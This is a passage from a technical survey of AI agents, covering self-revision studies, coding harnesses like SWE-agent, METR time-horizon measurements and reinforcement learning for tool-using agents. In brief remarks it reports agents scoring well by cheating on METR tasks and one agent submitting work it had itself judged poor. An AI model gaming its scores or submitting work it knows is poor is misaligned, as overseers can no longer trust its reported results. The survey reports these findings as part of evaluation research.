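| HLE | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |
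| Hangman | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7 | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Wordle | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.37 | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.42 → 0.44 |
| Codenames | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29 | 1.89 → 2.07 |

Scores rose in 31 of the 35 cases, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. On SAT, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average and turned right answers wrong on at most 2.1% of the problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse at Codenames because it replaced 98.7% of its clues, including good ones.

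To see whether tasks with easily checked answers gain more from revision, Stav and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate the 23 kinds of puzzle in BBEH on how easy an answer is to verify and how much reasoning the puzzle needs. The average gain had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of verification and 0.54 with reasoning, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Revision raised scores by 16.2 points on logic puzzles that give clues about who owns what, and lowered them by 4.3 points on recommending films, which the judges rated low on both scales. Completing sequences of brackets was an exception, gaining only 3.1 points despite the highest rating for ease of verification. For Gemini 3 Pro alone, the correlation with verification was a negligible 0.13.

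Gemini Pro, the strongest of the five, gained the least on BBEH's short answers and on HLE. Having less room to improve cannot fully explain this. On HLE, about two-thirds of its first answers were wrong, yet it gained only 1.2 points because it repaired 10.6% of all its answers and spoiled 9.3%. On BBEH's short answers it repaired about 9% of its errors, whereas Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite repaired about 24%. Stav and colleagues suggest that a stronger model may already correct itself while reasoning towards its first answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Li, who reports that stronger models repair a smaller share of their errors because those errors are deeper.

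Two of the objections from 2023 still apply to these gains. Revision took one or two extra calls to the model, and the experiment did not compare it with a vote or another method using the same number of calls. The prompts for BBEH were also unequal. The first required an answer in an exact format, while the revision prompt also allowed the model to think step by step. Some of the gain may therefore come from reasoning that a better first prompt would have produced. HLE is a cleaner test because its first prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite still gained 6.5 and 7 points there, on 200 questions.

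Intrinsic correction worked best on SAT, the task where an outside check would be easiest. This limits the result's practical value, because a short program can check an assignment perfectly, and an agent that can run code has little reason to check it by rereading.

### Answers that become readable

A score can also rise after revision because the scoring program can now read the answer. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, noticed that models sometimes ran out of space before stating a final answer, or copied a placeholder from the prompt instead of filling it in. The program marked these answers wrong. A revision that ended in the proper format then looked like a correction, even when the model had reached the same answer both times.

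Chen and colleagues therefore split the change in accuracy into three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{content}} + \Delta_{\text{recovered}} + \Delta_{\text{lost}}.$$

The first part covers questions where the program could read both answers. The others cover answers that became readable and answers that stopped being readable. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, gained 14.5 points on a multiple-choice test, but only 0.8 points came from changed content. As a check, the researchers kept the model's reasoning but forced it to end with an option letter, and the gain shrank to 5.3 points. Formatting thus explains most of the original gain, although the true effect of revision may be somewhat larger than 0.8 points.

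Bad formatting can also produce false losses. A 2-billion-weight version of the model lost 21.3 points on GSM8K when its revisions often hit the length limit, but only 1.7 points after the researchers improved the prompts and allowed longer answers. Most of the models in the study had 12 billion weights or fewer. Those with at least 4 billion seldom changed a readable answer, though they made small gains on short trivia questions. The two smallest models changed more answers and mostly did worse. Formatting errors could have affected any test of self-correction that reports only accuracy, including the earlier tests with negative results.

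### Deciding when to revise

Revision could still help if an agent had a way to identify which answers to leave alone. In September 2026, Zhang compared three policies: always keep the first answer, always accept the revision, or use a gate to choose whether to revise. The gate was a small statistical model that used features of the first answer, such as the language model's confidence and whether the answer had the right format. Because the gate ran before the language model was called again for a revision, it could also avoid that second call.

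The study covered 29 open models on GSM8K, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and questions about whether a pattern of correlations supports a causal claim (Corr2Cause). Always revising lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. These four cases show how differently the policies can turn out, in percent correct:

| Model and test | Keep | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
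| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 21.7 | 20.9 | 20.9 |

In the first case, the gate accepted useful revisions and blocked harmful ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the benefit came from revising, and the gate added 0.6 points. That model corrected 381 wrong answers but spoiled 44 of the 230 it had first got right, or 19%. Its first score of 17.4% is very low for school mathematics, on which GPT-3.5 scored 75.9% in 2023, so a large part of the gain may be recovery from a poor first attempt. In the third case, the gate prevented a gain of more than 27 points.

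Zhang also recorded which policy a selection step would have chosen for each of the 82 combinations. In ten of them, the chosen policy did worse than keeping the first answer. Zhang calls the results for the gate exploratory because the surviving records do not show in every case that the researchers tuned and tested it on separate questions. Training a gate also requires examples with known answers, so, like SCoRe, it relies on outside feedback collected earlier.

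The wording of the revision prompt also affected accuracy. On BoolQ, Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions while keeping their first answers fixed. All five instructions lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, and stronger encouragement to switch caused more errors than it corrected.

### Changes of mind during reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and sometimes interrupt it with a phrase such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate". DeepSeek-R1's developers called one such passage an "aha moment". If these interruptions are corrections, training has taught the models to correct themselves while producing their first answer, and comparing that answer with a revised one would miss those corrections.

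d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for them in more than a million chains of thought. They trained three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the smallest also on cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. GPT-4o then labelled the chains in which the model dropped one strategy for another. On a sample of mathematics problems, its labels agreed well with the majority view of human readers.

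Such changes of strategy were rare, and on mathematics they were associated with wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B changed strategy in 1.5% of its chains and was right in 28% of these, compared with 66% of the others. Llama 3.1-8B was right in 28% of chains with a change and 46% of those without. Part of the gap arises because models change strategy more often on hard problems. For the smallest model, comparing chains on the same problem reduced the gap from 18 points to about 8. On crosswords, raw accuracy was higher with a change (20%) than without (10%), but the difference was not statistically reliable after controlling for the clue.

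The results suggest that when a model visibly changes course, this is more often a sign of trouble than a correction. The labels depended on explicit cues such as "wait" or "actually", so the results do not rule out useful corrections made without such cues. The models were also far smaller than the leading reasoning models of 2026. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro add that research on trained correction, including SCoRe, needs to distinguish learning to reason better from learning to use the language of reflection.

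In another experiment, they ran the smallest model again after each answer, with an added line saying that it needed to reconsider and think step by step. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second run corrected 50,574 of the 320,000 answers and made 23,500 correct ones wrong. On crosswords, corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out.

This result is weaker evidence for intrinsic correction than it appears. Under the identity, the model repaired about 23% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of its right ones, so it gained because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same two rates, reconsidering would lower the accuracy of a model that started at 70% by about nine points.

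### Simple retries against Reflexion and LATS

Equal cost matters for agents with outside feedback too. Kapoor and colleagues reran several agents on HumanEval in April 2024 with a newer version of GPT-4 and recorded what each one cost. Their baseline ran the model again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the example tests that came with the problem. Another version also raised the temperature on later attempts, to make them more varied. These are the averages over five runs of the whole test:

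| Method with GPT-4 | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Up to five attempts | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Up to five attempts, rising temperature | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| LDB, a step-by-step debugger | 93.3% | $6.36 |

Reflexion and LATS scored slightly below a single attempt, and LATS cost more than 50 times as much as retries with rising temperature. Only the debugger matched those retries, and it cost over twice as much. With the June 2023 version of GPT-4, Reflexion solved 80.2%, compared with 86.5% for one attempt and 88.8% for plain retries.

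The comparison does not isolate the effect of written reflection, because the methods also used different tests. The retries used the examples in the problem statement, while Reflexion and LATS used model-written tests. A faulty test can lead an agent to rewrite a correct program, and when nine programs in ten are correct at the start, even a few such mistakes can offset the repairs. The retries stopped once a program passed the given examples, so they needed outside feedback just as much.

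Kapoor and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had attributed gains to planning, reflection and debugging without testing simple baselines. They left open whether those methods help on harder programming tasks, such as fixing bugs in real software projects.

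## Coding agents and the length of tasks they finish (2024–2026)

Each HumanEval problem requires one short function, and the problem description contains everything the model needs to write it. Fixing a bug in a real project can take an agent dozens of steps, because the bug may be anywhere in hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The agent has to find the bug, reproduce it, fix it and check that nothing else broke.

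Software suits the ReAct loop unusually well. Files, commands and error messages are text, so nobody has to describe the environment to the model, as people did for the kitchen robots. Most projects have tests, which give external feedback within seconds or minutes. Version control, which records every change to the code, lets the agent undo a bad edit.

### SWE-bench: bugs from real projects

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from 2,294 problems that developers had already solved in 12 open-source Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and kept those that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass.

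The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and must produce a patch. A program then applies the patch and runs the tests. Tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it must now pass, and tests that already passed must still pass. An agent may run the project's existing tests or write its own, but it does not see the tests used for scoring.

The average project had about 438,000 lines of code, and the developers' average fix changed 33 of them. The first experiments used no loop. A keyword search picked some files, and the model wrote a patch in one go. Claude 2, the best model, solved 2.0% of the problems. It solved only 4.8% even when given the files that the developers had edited, so finding the right file was not the main difficulty.

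Many later scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI released in 2024 after software developers screened them for clear descriptions and fair tests.

### Code as the action

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAct, in which the model writes a short Python program as its action. The harness runs the program and returns the output or the error message. Most agents at the time instead chose one tool per step and named it in a fixed text format.

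In one example, an agent must find the country where a phone is cheapest after exchange rates, taxes and shipping. With ordinary tool calls, the agent has to look up each figure for each country separately. With code, it can loop over the countries, store the results in variables and print the lowest price in a single action.

On 82 such tasks, a version of GPT-4 solved 74.4% with code, 53.7% with text commands and 52.4% with JSON commands. It also needed about two fewer turns per task with code. The tools were the same each time, so the 20-point gain came from the format of the actions. Code was the best format for 12 of the 17 models tested. Models are trained on a great deal of Python, which probably helps as much as being able to use loops and variables.

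### SWE-agent: an interface for the model

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued in *SWE-agent* that editors and command lines suit people, and that a model needs an interface designed around its own weaknesses. Their file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time. The search command lists the files that contain a match, and prompts the model to narrow the search if there are too many. The edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. If an edit introduces a syntax error, the harness rejects it and shows the model the error. The harness keeps only the last five observations in the context in full and shortens each older one to a single line.

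GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% of the full SWE-bench with this harness. To see which features mattered, the researchers changed them one at a time on a subset of 300 problems:

| Version | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 18.0 |
| Edits without the syntax check | 15.0 |
| No edit command | 10.3 |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0 |
| No search command | 15.7 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3 |
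| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7 |
| All observations kept in full | 15.0 |
| No worked example | 16.3 |
| Ordinary shell only | 11.0 |
| No loop, patch written from retrieved files | 2.7 |

The loop made the largest difference. Giving GPT-4 Turbo an ordinary shell raised its score from 2.7% to 11.0%, and the special interface added another seven points. A badly designed tool did more harm than having no tool. When the search tool showed one match at a time, the agent tended to step through every match until it ran out of budget or context.

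Over six runs on the same 300 problems, SWE-agent solved an average of 17.9% per run and 32.7% in at least one run. Retries would have added more than the interface did if there had been a way to recognise the right patch. The runs' totals differed by only about half a percentage point, so the three-point effects in the table are probably real, though each amounts to nine problems.

### Inside a modern coding harness

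Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have more tools and longer instructions than SWE-agent, but the same loop. Suppose a user reports that a calendar program crashes on 29 February. A typical run goes like this:

1. The harness assembles the context from its standing instructions, a description of each tool, any notes about the project and the user's request.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call in a fixed format, with the name of the tool and its arguments. Here it might call the shell with a command that searches for the function that reads dates. If an argument is missing, the harness returns an error instead of guessing. The fixed format replaces much of the fragile parsing that filled the code of Auto-GPT.
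3. The harness runs the command, usually in a restricted environment, and may ask the user before anything risky. It adds the output to the context and cuts it if it is very long.
4. The agent writes a small test with the date 29 February and confirms that it fails. After editing the function, it runs that test again and then the project's other tests. Any failure becomes the next observation.
5. When the context is nearly full, the harness shortens it. It can delete old observations, or ask the model to summarise the work so far and continue from the summary.
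6. On a long task, the agent also keeps a plan or a to-do list in a file, which it can reread after the harness has shortened the context.
7. The run ends when the model submits its work or replies without calling a tool. The harness also stops it at a limit on steps, tokens, time or money.

Shortening matters because the model processes the whole context at every step. If each step adds $b$ tokens, then over $n$ steps the model reads

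$$b + 2b + \ldots + nb = \frac{b\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. At 2,000 tokens per step, a hundred steps fill a context of 200,000 tokens, but the model reads about 10 million in total. Providers can store the processed form of an unchanged beginning and charge less for it, which removes part of the cost. In SWE-agent, shortening also improved the results, from 15.0% to 18.0%. The danger is that a summary may leave out something the agent needs. If it omits a failed fix, for instance, the agent may try the same fix again.

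### How little a harness needs

In July 2025 the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of Python. It drops SWE-agent's special viewer, search and edit commands, so the model has only a shell. Every command runs in a new process, and the harness keeps everything so far in the context as a plain list, without summarising it.

With Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, mini-SWE-agent solved 64.9% of SWE-bench Verified. The full SWE-agent solved 66.6% with the same model, and OpenHands, a larger open-source harness, solved 70.4%. Anthropic reported 72.7% from its own tests. Its harness, like mini-SWE-agent, was simple, with a shell and a file-editing tool, so the prompts and settings may explain the higher score better than the harness's complexity does.

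Scores across these four harnesses span about eight points. Changing the model inside mini-SWE-agent had a far larger effect. GPT-4o, from 2024, solved 21.6% of the problems, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, solved 74.4%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this test in February 2026, citing faulty test cases and signs that models had seen the solutions in training. Both concerns cast more doubt on comparisons between models than on comparisons between harnesses that run the same model.

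With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent's interface solved seven percentage points more tasks than a plain shell, which solved only 11%. A year later, SWE-agent led mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell, by less than two points. By then developers had trained models to work in a shell, so newer models needed less help from the interface to avoid mistakes.

### How errors compound

Even a small error rate per step can make an agent likely to fail a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 99% reliability per step, it has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps and a 37% chance of completing 100 ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$).

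But a failed test or an error message often exposes the mistake in time to fix it. Let $e$ be the chance of a mistake at each step and $r$ the share of mistakes that the agent notices and repairs. The chance of success becomes

$$\bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.9$, an agent completes a hundred steps successfully 90% of the time, and the chance of success falls to 50% after 693 steps. Raising $r$ from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles that length to about 1,386 steps. A modest improvement in catching errors can therefore greatly lengthen the tasks an agent finishes, even if it makes errors as often as before.

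Checking can also introduce errors if the agent changes work that was already right, as models often did when they revised answers without feedback. If the agent in this example also spoils 0.5% of its correct steps, its success rate over a hundred steps drops from 90% to 55%. Reliable tests help with both problems, since they expose faults and give the agent a reason to leave working code alone.

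In practice, an agent's mistakes are not independent. In SWE-agent's trajectories, an agent that tried to edit a file eventually made a valid edit 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed edit. Part of this drop occurs because difficult edits fail more often, but a failed attempt also leaves a misleading example in the context.

### Measuring tasks in human time

Steps are a poor unit for comparing agents, because one agent may do in a single command what another does in ten. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, which had tested early GPT-4 agents in 2023, proposed measuring a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

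To estimate it, METR had people and agents attempt 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the longer ones, which takes a specialist about eight hours, is to speed up a Python program by using a graphics processor. For each agent, METR then fitted a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

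METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the method worked on a later, larger set of tasks. The people timed on the tasks were contractors with about five years' relevant experience on average. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of their successful attempts, so times of one and four hours give two hours. Each agent makes six attempts per task, and reviewers look for runs that scored well by cheating. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

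The horizon of the leading models doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. METR (2026) confirmed this figure in January when it enlarged the set of tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning that the new set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours because too few of its tasks were hard enough.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results from harder tasks in November. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months, roughly half the earlier one. The two horizons alone imply a doubling every 4.2 months, but they come from different sets of tasks.

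### How far to trust the horizon

The trend is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results allowing for error in the times people took on the tasks, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR had given the hardest tasks to its best contractors, but this can't be tested with the public data.

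Horizon estimates also depend on the fitting method, especially near the top of the range, where the best models fail few tasks. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

Some doublings in task length add more difficulty than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth look less impressive, but not the growth since 2025, which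 took place above that range.

A 50% horizon also doesn't show how success varies between individual tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Plain retries could help GPT-5 on the tasks with mixed results, but would do little for those it always failed.

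The largest gap is between METR's tasks and ordinary work. The tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic score, and the human times are those of a capable newcomer to the project. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. The November tests also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

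*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general ability.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected horizons with data from inside AI companies, including OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). He extrapolated METR's measure to a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models on September 1. His central estimates from company data were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, making the extrapolated horizon 133 and 177 times as long, respectively.

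Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's 27-hour horizon is for 50% success, and the same model's horizon for 80% is always shorter, so 26.7 hours is probably too high even for METR's tasks. Some of the tasks researchers delegated may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But neither point seems enough to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. A 27-hour horizon is good evidence about self-contained software tasks with a clear test of success, but weak evidence about a day's office work.

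### Simple and commercial harnesses compared

Each time horizon measures a model and its harness together. METR chooses the harness for each model using a small set of practice tasks, and most of its measurements use one of two harnesses. One is a plain ReAct loop. In the other, Triframe, an adviser suggests a strategy at each step, several copies of the model propose actions, and other copies rate the proposals so that only the highest-rated one runs.

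In February 2026, METR (2026) tested many readers' suspicion that these homemade harnesses limited the models' performance. It ran the same tasks with Claude Code and Codex, which their makers had tuned for their own models, and repeated each comparison on many random resamples of the data (bootstrapping). With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat the ReAct loop in 50.7% of the resamples, nearly a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe looked somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

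The transcripts show habits that suit an interactive product. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more "if you want", although no user was there. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of another task, which limited the number of queries, it used most of them in a script that did not print the results.

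The test may understate what the commercial harnesses can do. METR adapted them to run without a user and considered the adaptation rough. METR also used GPT-5 instead of the version OpenAI trained for Codex. A small token budget is a less likely explanation, because raising Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so the best harness may depend on the model.

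These comparisons cover models from 2025 and do not rule out a large harness effect on particular kinds of task. But the growth in horizons is too large for harness design to explain. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a harness that doubled an agent's horizon would match less than four months of progress in models, and neither Claude Code nor Codex came close to doubling it.

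## Training models to reason and act (2022–2026)

What a model learns in training stays in its weights, whereas a harness helps only while it is running. As early as the ReAct paper, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller PaLM models on 3,000 HotpotQA trajectories in which ReAct had reached the right answer, training them to write such trajectories from the question alone. The fine-tuned ReAct agent with 8 billion weights beat every prompting method on the model with 62 billion, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the one with 540 billion.

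For comparison, Yao and colleagues trained the models on answers alone and on chains of thought without lookups. These models did much worse, and their scores soon fell with further training. The researchers argue that such training teaches a model to memorise facts, some of them invented, while ReAct trajectories teach it how to look facts up.

### Training on successful attempts

The recipe came from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, who had used it for reasoning without tools:

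1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every problem in a training set, with a few worked examples in its prompt.
2. A program keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, the program supplies the correct answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. Successful attempts join the training data without the hint.
4. Fine-tuning on everything kept so far in this round produces a new model, which returns to step 1. The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

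Without step 3, the model would train only on its successes and learn nothing from problems it cannot solve. For example, if the model is told that "grocery cart" is the answer to a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, it can work backwards to a reason. The fine-tuning in step 4 always starts from the original model, to avoid overfitting.

With STaR, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. It scored 60.0% when trained to answer directly, and a fine-tuned model 30 times larger scored 73.0%. STaR needed the correct answer to every training problem, and it kept any reasoning that reached that answer, even by a lucky guess.

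*FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to agents but took the trajectories from a stronger model. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 500 successful GPT-4 trajectories raised its HotpotQA score from 14.8% to 26.2%. Fine-tuning also raised GPT-3.5's score from 31.4% to 39.2%, still below the 42.0% that GPT-4 reached with an ordinary ReAct prompt. When the search tool returned nothing half the time, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 lost less accuracy than the prompted version, falling to 33.6% rather than 20.8%.

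Training on too few trajectories can fail or produce an agent that does worse than a prompted one. The Llama models could not learn the format from 200 trajectories. In a similar experiment in *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024), an agent trained on 162 successful ChatGPT trajectories scored 27.8% on HotpotQA, while a prompted ReAct agent scored 32.0%.

FireAct uses distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger one's output, so it cannot improve the strongest model. In *Re-ReST*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore trained agents only on data from models of the same size. Llama-2-13B attempted each of 5,000 HotpotQA questions three times, and training on its successes raised its score on new questions from 20.0% to 27.6%. The agent had solved only 37.1% of the training questions, so Dou and colleagues added a second model, a reflector, which tried to correct each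 failed attempt using the feedback on it. Adding the successful corrections to the training data raised the score to 29.6%. The agent was tested without the reflector, so it needed no feedback during the test.

In the household game ALFWorld, the same method raised Llama-2-7B's success rate from 8.9% to 37.3% without the reflector, and adding the reflector raised it another 14.1 points. These gains were much larger than on HotpotQA, probably because the untrained model was poor at following the game's format and commands.

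Aksitov, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2023), in *ReST meets ReAct*, repeated the cycle of acting and training, and used a model to judge the trajectories. After two rounds, a small model performed about as well as the prompted large model that had started the process, though it had only about a hundredth as many weights.

### Reinforcement learning on whole trajectories

A model trained only to imitate successes doesn't learn what to avoid. Reinforcement learning also uses failures, and it doesn't need example trajectories, which are expensive to collect. *SAGE* (2026) describes how Jin and colleagues trained a search agent in 2025 by rewarding it whenever its final answer matched the answer key. For a coding agent, a test suite can supply the reward.

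Many of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues published in 2024. It compares several attempts at the same task with one another. The search agent in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), for instance, is built on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and can search the web and open pages. It makes eight attempts at each question. Another model judges the answers, and the training program turns each attempt's reward $R_i$ into an advantage:

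$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of the eight attempts find the right answer and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Training makes the model more likely to produce the text of the two successes and less likely to produce that of the six failures.

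Rare outcomes count for more. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the useful questions are those the model only sometimes gets right.

The loss that training minimises, in the notation of *Agent-Reflex*, has the core

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\chi_{i,k}\,\min\big(\rho_{i,k}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,k},\,1-\epsilon_c,\,1+\epsilon_c)\,\hat{A}_i\big)\Big].$$

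The ratio $\rho_{i,k}$ is the probability of token $k$ in attempt $i$ under the updated model, divided by its probability when the agent wrote it. Clipping limits how much one batch of attempts can change that ratio. With $\epsilon_c = 0.2$, once the probability of a token from a successful attempt has risen by 20%, raising it further does not improve the clipped objective. The full loss usually adds a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model.

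The mask $\chi_{i,k}$ is 1 for tokens that the agent wrote and 0 for tokens that came from a tool. When a search returns a page about the High Plains, the agent reads the page, but training does not teach it to produce that page. Without the mask, the update would also raise or lower the probability of the page's words, which the model did not write. The 2022 fine-tuning of PaLM had no such mask, so it also trained the models to predict tool outputs.

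All the tokens the agent generates in an attempt share the same advantage, so a pointless search gets +1.73 if the attempt succeeds and a clever one gets −0.58 if the attempt fails. Over thousands of questions, training should reinforce the useful habits, but it is slow to distinguish the steps that mattered from those that didn't.

*OpenForgeRL* (2026) examined what reinforcement learning adds to an agent already trained on example trajectories. After reinforcement learning, the agent used specialised tools more, and the share of its tool calls that went to a general-purpose shell fell from 22.6% to 13.9%. It also checked its own work more often and recovered better from failed commands, though recovery remained its weakest skill.

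According to *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026), a side effect of this kind of training is that agents make more and more unnecessary tool calls, even for facts they already know. Penalising calls can make an agent avoid the useful ones too. The paper's method has the agent attempt each training question with and without tools, and uses the comparison to teach it when a tool is necessary. Tool calls fell by 18%, and accuracy rose by 1.85 points on average.

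### Thinking between tool calls

A ReAct prompt from 2022 included examples that put the label "Thought" before each piece of reasoning, and the model copied the pattern. Reasoning models don't need such examples because they learn to produce thoughts in training. The web-search agent in *WebSailor* (2025) still follows ReAct's order. It writes its thinking between a pair of markers, calls a tool in a fixed format, receives the response, and thinks again. After at most 30 calls, it writes an answer.

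Because the mask leaves thoughts in the loss, reinforcement learning changes them along with the actions. A habit that tends to precede success, such as checking a date before answering, becomes more common even though nobody wrote an example of it. Training also weakens the criticism by Verma and colleagues, since a trained agent has no examples in its context to copy.

Yao and colleagues also trained models on trajectories with the thoughts removed. These acting-only agents did worse than the trained ReAct agents but clearly better than the models trained without lookups, so on HotpotQA, learning to search seems to have mattered more than learning to think between searches. FireAct suggests that agents also benefit from learning when not to use tools. Adding training trajectories with only a single thought and an answer raised GPT-3.5's score from 39.2% to 41.0%.

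In *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (September 2026), Light, Cui and colleagues trained a coding agent on its own written reviews of past attempts. In one version, the review of a successful attempt had to explain how the agent could have solved the task more directly. After ten updates, the agent trained on these reviews wrote 11.7% fewer tokens and took 13.1% fewer turns than one trained on ordinary reviews, although nothing in the training penalised length. The training shortened thoughts and actions together, so the result gives no separate estimate of how much the thinking helped.

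### Reflection as a training signal

Reflexion kept its lessons in the model's context, so they were lost when the context ended. In 2026 several groups tried to train such lessons into the model's weights, as SCoRe had done for correcting answers without tools.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, published in February, built a Reflexion-style retry into the training loop:

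1. The model attempts a task and receives feedback and a reward.
2. If the reward is too low, the model writes a reflection on how to improve, drawing on a store of reflections that have worked before.
3. The model tries again with the reflection in its context. The reflection receives the same reward as the second attempt.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both attempts and the reflection.
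5. The model also trains to produce the successful second attempt from the task alone, without the reflection.

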